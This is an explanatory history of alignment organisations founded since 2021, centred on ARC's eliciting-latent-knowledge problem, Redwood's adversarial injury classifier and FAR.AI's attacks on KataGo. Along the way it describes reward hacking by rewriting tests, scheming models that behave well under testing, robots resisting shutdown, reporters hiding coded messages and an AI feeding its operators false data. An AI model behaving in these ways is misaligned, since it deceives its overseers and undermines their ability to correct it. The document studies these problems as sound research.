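# The Alignment Research Center and the alignment nonprofits and start-ups founded since 2021

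## What alignment research is and who did it before 2021

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system try to do what its users or developers intend. In 2020, most people working on it were at one long-standing charity, a few university centres and two AI companies. From 2021 on, researchers and donors founded new organisations devoted entirely or almost entirely to alignment. The first was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that the researcher Paul Christiano set up in April 2021 after leaving OpenAI. Several of the later founders also came from the older institutions, and what happened to those institutions was a large part of why people wanted new ones.

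### The problem

In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on alignment research, Christiano defined a system as *intent aligned* if it is trying to do what you want it to do. His stock example of failure is an AI that works towards a future full of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. The definition covers what a system aims at but not how well it does, so an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its user wants them still counts as aligned.

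Some researchers objected to how much this definition leaves out. Under it, helping people work out their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems become matters of competence, which makes them look less pressing. Christiano replied that he does think those problems are less urgent, and that they probably call for different techniques. A harder objection concerns the word "trying". When a system badly misunderstands what its user wants and acts on that misunderstanding, the definition does not settle where honest error stops and a different goal begins. In practice, researchers have worked with the clear cases.

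The difficulty starts with how developers make these systems. They train a model by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until it does well on some score, rather than writing out its behaviour as rules. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method Christiano helped to develop at OpenAI, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and training pushes the main model towards answers that the second model rates highly. The score is a proxy for what people want and sometimes measures it poorly.

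*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the training or test signal in ways the designers did not intend, as when a coding model rewarded for passing tests rewrites the tests. Badly chosen objectives did damage before language models existed, if the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell is right about social media. In *Progress Report 2020*, Russell (2020) says that content-selection systems have driven people towards extremes by maximising users' "engagement".

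*Scheming*, or deceptive alignment, means behaving well under training or testing in order to pursue a different goal later. A model would be scheming if it worked out that its developer was testing it, followed every rule until release, and then stopped. Reward hacking often leaves traces, such as an altered test that anyone reading the code can see. But a scheming model may give the same answers as an aligned one throughout a test, so more testing of the same kind will not tell them apart.

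That is one reason researchers are interested in *interpretability*, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computation. If researchers found the internal signal that marks a statement as false, they could compare it with the model's answers to users.

In a talk he gave while at OpenAI, Christiano described alignment as a broad set of subgoals, from inferring human preferences to verifying the properties of advanced systems. In 2020, the institutions doing alignment research were working on quite different subgoals.

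### Who worked on it in 2020

The oldest of them was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity in Berkeley. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it under another name in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 its main work was agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make choices when it is itself part of the world it reasons about. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to finding a way to build advanced AI without gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights by which nearly all current systems learn.

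By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders had lost faith in the 2017 programme. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing their main efforts on it. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Outsiders are less able to judge because MIRI kept most of the work unpublished by default. Lack of money does not seem to be the cause. According to MIRI (2025), 2020 was the year of its largest team and highest spending ($7.7 million) between 2019 and 2024.

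In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) said that the alignment field was very unlikely to move fast enough to prevent human extinction, and put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI (2024) said in its June newsletter that it had since parted ways with its agent foundations researchers. By the end of 2025 it was promoting Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and drafting treaty language, while still supporting a small amount of in-house alignment research.

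Some people did not read MIRI's record as evidence about the alignment problem itself. Lisa Thiergart, then on MIRI's staff, wrote in a dissenting footnote to the 2024 update that she thought MIRI had most to offer through research over the medium to long term. A reader commented on the update that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence that the problem is hopeless. I find no good answer to that in the update. The same argument is also a reason to support new groups with their own ideas, though it doesn't guarantee that any of them will succeed.

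The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell and other academics founded at Berkeley in 2016, had nine faculty investigators and about 25 doctoral students by September 2020. Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. CHAI's alternative is the assistance game, in which the human and the machine are both scored on how well the outcome satisfies the human's preferences. Only the human knows these preferences, so the machine has to learn them from what the human does.

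CHAI's "off-switch game" shows why that uncertainty might be useful. Suppose a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Let U be the plan's value to the person, and let switching off be worth 0. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average value the robot expects. If the person knows U and blocks the plan exactly when U is negative, then deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than E[U] or 0. A plan with a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10 is worth 2 if the robot acts at once and 6 if it defers.

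The advantage vanishes once the robot is certain of U. Russell concedes that a robot can therefore still resist shutdown if it wrongly believes it has perfect knowledge of human preferences. The argument also needs a person who can tell a good plan from a bad one, an assumption that ARC questioned in its first research problem. CHAI continues at Berkeley under Russell. Adam Gleave, one of its doctoral students, later co-founded the nonprofit FAR.AI.

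The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the risk from advanced AI to a wide readership. According to FHI's website, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In FHI's final report, quoted in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*, longtime researcher Anders Sandberg described a "gradual suffocation" by the faculty. He also acknowledged, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, that the institute might have needed to put more into university politics. These are the institute's own accounts, and the faculty may see it differently. Still, a centre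 that needs its host's consent to hire or raise money is in a weak position, and a separate legal entity avoids that problem. Owain Evans, who worked on AI honesty at FHI, later started an independent group, Truthful AI.

The two companies were DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, and OpenAI in San Francisco. DeepMind's safety researchers studied, among other things, what happens when an agent learns its goal while it acts. In a 2020 paper, DeepMind's Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg and FHI's Stuart Armstrong showed how such an agent can manipulate the learning process, and under what conditions it cannot. DeepMind, now called Google DeepMind, still does safety research.

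Christiano led OpenAI's language model alignment team. In 2023 the company announced a more ambitious "superalignment" team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Leike, who had moved from DeepMind. Newsio's *OpenAI dissolves team focused on long-term AI risks* (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, in the week both men left. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, a commentary on the departures, Leike said afterwards that OpenAI had given the team too few resources and broken its public commitments on computing power.

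### Two routes out of OpenAI

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, then the most powerful language model, and launched its first commercial product. On 29 December OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, a vice president, was leaving. Jack Clark and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah left around the same time. The three founded Anthropic with other former colleagues in 2021, and it raised $124 million in its first funding round. Christiano announced in January 2021 that he was leaving OpenAI too.

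Anthropic trains frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) and sells access to them under the name Claude. Its founders argue that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models, and that a leading company can influence how others behave. Training such models costs far more than donors have usually given to alignment, so Anthropic relies on investors and customers. ARC does not train frontier models. Christiano wanted to work on theoretical questions, which need only a few researchers and a modest budget.

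The two groups stayed on good terms. Christiano was among the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of the company's directors. Staff also kept moving. The OpenAI co-founder John Schulman left for Anthropic in 2024, citing a wish "to deepen my focus on AI alignment", as DatacenterDynamics' *One OpenAI co-founder joins Anthropic, another takes leave of absence* reported.

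### Nonprofits, companies and what each must disclose

Founders of an alignment organisation in the United States have mostly chosen among four arrangements.

| Form | Can it take investment? | Can someone buy it? | What must it disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) nonprofit | No. It has no owners and issues no shares; it lives on donations, grants and fees | No. It can sell assets at a fair price, but the proceeds stay in charitable use | A public yearly tax return, Form 990, with income, spending and top salaries |
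| Fiscally sponsored project | No. Donors give to an existing charity, which holds the money for the project | No, though it can move to another charity or become one | Usually nothing of its own; its money sits inside the sponsor's Form 990 |
| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Yes | Yes | In Delaware, a report to shareholders at least every two years, which it need not publish |
| Ordinary private company | Yes | Yes | Very little in the US; yearly accounts in Britain |

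All four can sell products or services, though a charity pays tax on business income unrelated to its purpose. Fiscal sponsorship suits a group that wants to start work before it has a board, a bank account and tax-exempt status. The sponsor usually takes a fee and is responsible for how the project spends the money. This arrangement makes finances harder to trace afterwards than the other nonprofit arrangements do.

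A charity that files its own Form 990 is easier to follow, but the public copy normally leaves out donors' names, and with extensions a charity can file more than ten months after its financial year ends. US law also restricts how much a charity may lobby. MIRI acknowledged this when it turned to policy, and said it worked with organisations whose structures leave them freer to campaign. A charity has no shareholders, so MIRI could write off its main research programme and change its purpose without owing anyone a financial return. It did have to persuade donors again. Its first fundraiser in six years, in December 2025, raised $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds, by its own count.

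A public benefit corporation (PBC) has shareholders, but its charter also names a public purpose that directors must weigh against the shareholders' financial interests. This protects directors who turn down a profitable but harmful course. It protects the public much less, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty. Anthropic is a PBC. Founders can also combine legal forms. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and now consists of a foundation and a PBC.

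### Which organisations belong to this history

In this report, a dedicated alignment organisation is one founded in 2021 or later, mainly or only to work on alignment, whatever its legal form. This definition excludes MIRI and CHAI, which were founded earlier, and alignment teams inside companies, universities and governments. It includes METR, which began as ARC's evaluations team and became an independent nonprofit in December 2023.

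Anthropic was founded in 2021, but it is not an alignment organization in the sense used here because its main business is training and selling models. It does employ many alignment researchers, possibly more than any of the nonprofits. It is included for comparison because its founders left OpenAI at nearly the same time as Christiano, with many of the same worries, but chose to build models commercially instead of starting a research nonprofit as he did.

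The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit founded in 2022, is harder to classify. It does technical research, some of it on alignment, but it also advocates policy, trains newcomers to the field and works on other dangers, such as the deliberate misuse of AI. It is best known for a one-sentence statement from 2023, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because its work is so broad, this report uses it as a comparison, to show what a safety nonprofit can do when alignment is only part of its work.

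## 2021: the Alignment Research Center and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano spent his first months after OpenAI planning, doing some theoretical research and taking time off. On 26 April 2021 he announced ARC, a nonprofit that would work on intent alignment, in *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (Christiano, 2021). He was its only researcher at the time, but he wanted to build a small team of theorists. Over the medium term he also expected to try out the methods that came from the theory, help AI companies adopt them, and work on forecasting and strategy. He saw a good chance of "big alignment improvements within the next few years".

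Christiano did not explain in the announcement why he wanted to do this outside a company, though the modest needs of theoretical work may be part of the reason. In a comment that year, he said he had stopped doing theory for a while because he wanted to help get applied work going. He denied that he was returning to theory because he had decided that existing alignment algorithms weren't ready.

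According to the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring!*, the center still had only two researchers in early 2022, Christiano and Mark Xu, and wanted to hire one or two more.

### The builder and the breaker

Most ideas for preventing misalignment depend on facts about neural networks that nobody can be sure of in advance, such as what large models learn and how they behave in unfamiliar situations. Christiano wanted a training method that would work however those facts turned out. In *My research methodology* (2021), he called an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wanted a method for which nobody could tell a plausible story of how it would produce such an AI.

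ARC turned this into a game between two roles, which one researcher can play alone. A "builder" proposes a strategy for training a model. A "breaker" describes a situation in which a model trained that way would go badly wrong. The builder may reply that the situation contradicts itself, or that training would produce a good model after all. If the reply fails, ARC rejects the strategy on paper, however unlikely the situation is. ARC also rejects a strategy if it needs much more computing power than ordinary training, since developers who skipped it would have an advantage.

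In one of his failure stories, Christiano imagined an AI that predicts everything, including human behaviour, by simulating atoms, so that people could not find the things they cared about in its model of the world. The story turned out to be impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that computer. But he found that a less extreme version, in which the AI's concepts are merely lower-level or stranger than ours, caused the same problem, so he kept the objection and went back to looking for a better algorithm.

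The task may be impossible with this approach, and Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that survives at 25–50%. But he expected to work faster, since thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice. He expected toy cases to be enough for much of the work, and thought a method that survived would have a good chance of holding up even if future AI looked quite different from today's. He also hoped to learn something from failure, if it led him to a simple situation in which misalignment seemed unavoidable.

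### A vault, a diamond and two reporters

In December 2021, ARC published its first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It asks how to train a model to report what it internally represents about the world when people cannot check its answers, a problem called ELK in the report. Many researchers had already described similar problems. In *ARC's first technical report*, ARC described its main contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seems hard.

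The report's running example is a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has so many locks, sensors and moving parts that no person can operate it well, so an AI does. The AI's central component is a *predictor*, a model that predicts what the vault's camera will show next from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good. The AI learns to imitate their judgements and searches for actions whose predicted footage they would judge to be good.

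If the search is powerful enough, some of those actions will be too complicated for anyone to follow. One plan might keep the diamond safe, while another might let a thief swap it for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the footage would look equally good in each case. But to predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the predictor must somehow take the theft into account. In that sense it "knows" about the theft, and people would reject the plan if they knew too.

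More cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues wanted to ask the predictor directly rather than rely on them. A sufficiently capable system could find a way round the extra cameras too, and they thought it dangerous to be in a permanent contest with one's own AI.

To do this, they imagined adding a *reporter*, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train the reporter is to reward correct answers about situations that people understand completely, and hope that it is also honest about situations they don't understand.

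The breaker's reply depends on two reporters that training might produce. Suppose the predictor and the human each model the world with a Bayes net, a web of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A *direct translator* works out the value of the human's variable from the predictor's variables. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

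| What happens | What the camera shows | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label it for training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it after undetectable tampering | A diamond | No | Yes | No |

Let x be a situation, z(x) the predictor's internal state and v(x) the actions and footage. The translator's answer is T(z(x)) and the simulator's is H(v(x)). The training data contain only situations in which people can tell what happened, so T(z(x)) = H(v(x)) = the correct label for every x in the data. Both reporters therefore have the same training error, and the data do not steer gradient descent toward either one.

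Adding more examples of the same kind doesn't help, and mislabeled ones make things worse, because the simulator reproduces the person's mistake and scores better than the translator. A developer who ended up with the simulator would still have a system that searches for plans that look good to people. ARC claimed only that training could produce a simulator under this strategy, not that it would, but under the rules of the game that possibility is enough to reject the strategy.

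The breaker has to describe a case in which the model gives a clearly wrong answer even though it represents the truth internally. The question must be about something concrete that both people and the model understand. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of "knowing", but they argued that they could postpone one because every strategy so far had failed on cases where nobody would seriously dispute what the model knew.

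### Remedies that failed on paper

Perhaps the training data could include tricks that fool an observer. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to deceive colleagues watching the footage, and then supply the true labels. Suppose the vault's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who considers only three others will miss it, so a reporter that imitates this observer will get the answer wrong.

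The breaker responds with a better simulator that checks for all hundred weaknesses. This simulator answers every training question as well as the translator does, but it still fails when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

AI assistants could try to teach people such facts, but gradient descent may acquire knowledge much more efficiently than any process people can follow. Christiano and colleagues cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Training a stronger version might take far fewer resources than training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If so, people could not catch up with the predictor using comparable resources, and a reporter that simulated the best-informed human would still miss some tampering.

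ARC therefore turned from the data to the inner structure of the reporter. A developer can add a penalty during training so that, of two reporters with equal scores, training selects the one with the lower penalty.

*Penalising complexity* favours honesty as long as the translator's dictionary from the predictor's concepts to ours is smaller than the simulator. This looks promising because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the translator needs only the dictionary. But the simulator's size, C, depends only on the human's model, while the dictionary's size, D(n), can grow with the size n of the predictor, and ARC could find no upper limit on D(n). If the predictor represents the world as fields and atoms, even saying how many people are in a room could require a very long translation.

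*Penalising computing time* has a better chance. The simulator must reason through the human's model to answer even one question, whereas the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. But if the predictor has, say, ten trillion variables, just looking at the relevant ones could take longer than imitating a person. The builder can reply that imitation also becomes slow when the human's reasoning problem is very hard. Suitable training questions are difficult to find, though, because they must be hard for the simulator but answerable by the translator. Neither could decode an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever set of questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

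A variation on this idea penalises reporters for reading the later stages of the predictor's computation. The theft comes before the footage that might reveal it, so an honest reporter should be able to stop early. The counterexample is a thief who first disables the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is disabled, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft may not happen. A reporter can therefore lower its penalty by stopping at that point and answering that the diamond is safe.

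*Consistency checks* compare a reporter's answers across many situations. For example, two situations might have nearly identical actions and footage, with tampering obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only when a person could see it will produce a suspicious pattern of answers. To avoid detection, a dishonest reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across a huge number of situations, which might be harder than answering honestly.

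ARC's counterexample is a reporter that gives whatever answers look consistent under the checks a person can apply. The difficulty of passing those checks depends mostly on the human's model, so for a large enough predictor, passing them by deceit could still be easier than translating what the predictor knows. This seems the weakest of the counterexamples given here. ARC had no general recipe for cheating, and Christiano and colleagues called the argument "very far from watertight".

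They nevertheless thought ELK might contain much of the difficulty of alignment. With a solution, they hoped to construct a training score that a powerful AI could safely maximise, since the people setting the score would know the plain facts about a plan's effects. This would not rule out scheming, but they expected the same techniques to help there, as both problems require training to select an honest model over a dishonest one with the same score.

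Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a worst-case solution, and a 25% chance that a year's work would bring major progress that changed ARC's picture of the problem. His co-authors had different views.

### The prize

ARC then invited the public to play the builder. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that survived every counterexample described so far. An entry could qualify without solving the problem, as long as the breaker had to assume something new to defeat it. The top prize was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

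In the first round, which closed in mid-January 2022, ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. The largest award was $20,000, to Sam Marks. In a copy of the announcement that names the winners, ARC adds that it would have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000, but he was ineligible as a member of its board.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, according to its *ELK prize results*. It paid $274,000 in total and did not award the $50,000 prize. Excluding honourable mentions, the average prize was about $7,800.

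Marks proposed using the fact that the world usually changes gradually. In a series of thefts, the robber might put up a false screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The honest answers would hardly change, but the simulator's answer would flip from "stolen" to "safe" once the screen went up too fast to see, so training could penalise abrupt changes. ARC replied that the predictor's internal state might not vary smoothly with the world. If the predictor stored its description of the world as sentences, adding the word "not" would be a tiny change in the state but would correspond to a large change in the world.

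The most popular family of entries rewarded the reporter for being useful to a second AI, which might, for instance, use the reporter's answers to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. ARC objected that the reporter could hide a code in its answers by varying the wording or, if the rules prevented that, by making up details that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. The second AI would then get useful information from false answers.

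Other entrants suggested starting with a weak predictor, for which honesty may well be the simplest policy, and updating the reporter in small steps as the predictor improved. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest. ARC answered that a predictor may at some point acquire a completely new way of representing the world. The honest reporter would then need a new way to translate those representations into human terms, and switching to simulating a human might be a smaller change.

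ARC said that several entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples it had not seen before, and that their number and quality surprised it. It also admitted that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. Most explored approaches it had already considered. This may suggest that ARC had covered the natural ideas well, though the evidence is weaker than if the entrants had started independently, because they all worked from the same report and answered the same list of counterexamples.

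The contest was also meant to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute to it. Jacob Hilton, who won money in the first round, later joined ARC.

### Is the worst case the right test?

Many people told Christiano that he had set himself an impossible task, because any algorithm must fail under some conditions. He answered with an analogy to theoretical computer science, where he had found that researchers surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand why they can't. He admitted that his 50% estimate came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions", and that feasibility was one of his biggest concerns. One weakness of the analogy is that a computer scientist can specify a hard case exactly, down to each point and line of a network, but nobody can fully specify a story about the world. Christiano accepted this difference and pointed to early cryptography,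 where people worked with loose ideas of "cheating" and "learning a secret" before they had exact definitions.

This looseness matters in practice because someone has to decide when a failure story is good enough. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, pressed Christiano on this in the comments. For years Christiano had worked on iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard questions into smaller ones and gives them to AI assistants. Early critics had said it would struggle with tasks such as translation if the people involved knew only one of the two languages. Shah asked why this sort of objection had later become a reason to look for another algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, and that he had probably never had a version of amplification without a failure story. Until mid-2017 he had thought that something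 like it could work without too many big changes. ARC's choice of what to work on therefore depended a good deal on judgement, even with a low standard for failure stories.

Another complaint was that no real network reasons using tidy Bayes nets. ARC agreed, but doubted that an alignment method that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on messy reasoning. This seems a good reason to reject general claims of safety, but it is less convincing as a guide to practice. A counterexample shows that a method could fail, but a developer choosing between several imperfect methods needs to know how often each one will. ARC itself said that its hard cases "may or may not come up in practice".

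Optimists about ELK had more specific reasons to set the worst case aside. Some expected ordinary training to produce honest answers, or interpretability to reveal dishonest ones. Others thought that weaker AI systems, which people can still supervise, would solve the problem before it became serious. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work if both hopes failed, particularly if AI advanced too quickly for anyone to develop a new approach in time. They did not claim to have refuted either hope. They added that experimenters would know what to measure if they understood how each strategy could fail.

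Christiano also didn't think that theory could replace experiments. He thought there was about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work mattered. Even if ARC found a good algorithm on paper, he expected the applied work that followed to take orders of magnitude more effort, so he wanted both kinds of research to proceed at the same time. Machine-learning researchers had told ARC that theory lacks feedback from reality, and ARC replied that counterexamples provide it. Counterexamples do catch bad ideas quickly, but they can't expose a mistaken assumption that builder and breaker share, which experiments can.

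### ELK in 2026

Christiano and colleagues hoped to be well on the way to either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard by the end of 2022. As of 2026, no worst-case solution is publicly known. The Alignment Research Center later described a new open problem, "formalizing the presumption of independence", as central to its approach to ELK. Its work on this problem led to its research on heuristic arguments, reasoned but unproved derivations that remain open to revision.

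Experimenters took up the easier question of whether they can recover the knowledge encoded in existing models. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that studies language models, names ARC's report as the origin of its project in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. It observes that people usually find out what a model has encoded by asking it in one way or another.

In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI tried to recover correct answers from language models' internal activations rather than their output. They trained the models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. A simple classifier applied to the activations could usually still find the correct answer, although it did less well on questions harder than those it was trained on.

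This gives some hope that current models represent many facts in a form that people can find. But the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers, so they could check whether their classifier was right. In ARC's hard case nobody knows the right answers, so a classifier that had learned to predict what people believe would look just as good.

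## 2021–2022: Redwood Research, FAR.AI and the first experimental nonprofits

ARC rejected an alignment method as soon as somebody could describe a plausible way for it to fail. Other researchers instead tested methods on existing models and studied how and why the methods failed. Experiments can reveal failures that nobody would have imagined, but today's models may fail for reasons that won't matter later. For example, a small model may let harmful content through because it doesn't understand the content, and researchers can learn little from that about a capable model with the wrong goal.

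According to DirJournal's *Redwood Research* (2026), Nate Thomas, Buck Shlegeris and Bill Zito founded Redwood Research in Berkeley in 2021 to do applied alignment research. Thomas, a physicist by training, was its first chief executive, and Shlegeris had worked at MIRI. Christiano joined the board and proposed the nonprofit's first project.

### Stories without injuries

In that project, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tested how close they could come to eliminating one kind of mistake in a model (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). Ordinary training is poorly suited to this because the training data may contain no inputs that cause a very rare failure. In *adversarial training*, people or programs search for inputs on which the model fails. The developers then add those inputs to the training data with the right labels and repeat the process.

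Redwood used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model generated a fourth sentence from three sentences of fan fiction. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced a physical injury to a character. If the estimate exceeded a set threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. An injury that got past the classifier counted as a failure. People can usually recognise an injury in a story, so Redwood avoided the central difficulty of ELK, where nobody can label the cases that matter most.

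Contractors labelled about 166,000 snippets to train the first classifier. Three rounds of attacks followed. In the first, contractors wrote their own descriptions of injuries, looking for ones that the classifier scored below 5%. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the descriptions that had succeeded. For the third, Redwood built a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool offered plausible replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. The three rounds added nearly 19,000 examples to the training data.

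In one story that fooled the original classifier, the narrator insists he is fine while another character tells him to look at his hand, and the next sentence begins "It's your only one!"

Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find one failure (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
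| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Failures therefore took about twice as long to find. Raters also liked the filtered story sentences about as much as unfiltered ones, even when Redwood set the threshold at about 0.2%, at which the classifier rejected roughly a quarter of harmless snippets.

However, adversarial training made no visible difference on ordinary text. Of 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of these. With so few failures, the test could not have detected a modest improvement.

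Four months after the paper, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* gave a much less favourable account. The team had wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, but it "fell well short of that target". With the tool, one researcher took about 40 minutes to produce a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by nonsense about patrol vehicles. The classifier assigned it a 0.1% chance of containing an injury. The team said the tone of its first announcement had been "too positive".

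Search times did double, but mostly for mild failures. Redwood had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as they could while keeping an injury in the story, so they tended to submit borderline cases, such as a hint that somebody had slit a throat the day before. Redwood also updated the classifier only once while collecting the final round of attacks, which let contractors reuse any trick that worked. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of these attacks without getting better at spotting injuries elsewhere.

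Redwood Research thought its own mistakes could explain the result, so it did not conclude that adversarial training fails. It also found a problem with the task, which was that the classifier could miss an injury simply because it didn't understand the scene. A larger model would have done better, but researchers would have learned little about alignment from the improvement. The disasters that most worry alignment researchers require skill, as when an AI hacks into the data centre it runs in and feeds its operators false data. A model that can do this should also be able to refrain. Redwood therefore wanted future experiments to use tasks in which a model has to be competent to fail.

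### Beating a superhuman Go program

FAR.AI showed that even very strong Go programs can fail badly. Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins founded the nonprofit in Berkeley in 2022 for research that needs more engineers and computing power than a university group usually has but offers companies no obvious profit. FAR.AI hosts several research projects with different agendas. It also runs a shared office and organises workshops for researchers from universities, companies and governments. Five of the Go study's eleven authors were affiliated with FAR.AI, and most of the others, including Stuart Russell, were at UC Berkeley.

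In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue.

The researchers trained an adversary by having it play KataGo repeatedly and learn from its own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network on any position but had no access to its weights. An untrained adversary would have lost almost every game to the full program, so training began against early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

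The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They trained a new adversary against this defended version, and it learned to exploit a different weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

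| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

KataGo had the passing defence in the first two rows but not in the last two. When searching 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players. When searching ten million, it takes over an hour to make a single move on good consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

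The adversary plays Go badly, and amateurs can beat it. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the authors, learned its attack by studying its games, and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. Other players later used the same kind of attack against several other strong programs.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the adversary lost all 50 games against the newest network, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different version of the attack.

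The attackers now needed more computing power for each gain in win rate, so they thought that much more adversarial training might eventually make exploiting KataGo impractical. In 2024, FAR.AI researchers tested three defences, including repeated rounds of adversarial training and a different type of network, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

These results are strong evidence that very good average performance does not by itself make a system reliable in the worst case. They bear less directly on alignment, because KataGo was playing to win and had no hidden goal. The closest parallel is reward hacking, in which a language model may learn during training to exploit flaws in the model that scores its answers. But Go programs may be unusually easy to exploit, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged, and developers cannot use the win rates to estimate how often this will happen with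 a language model.

### Testing explanations by swapping activations

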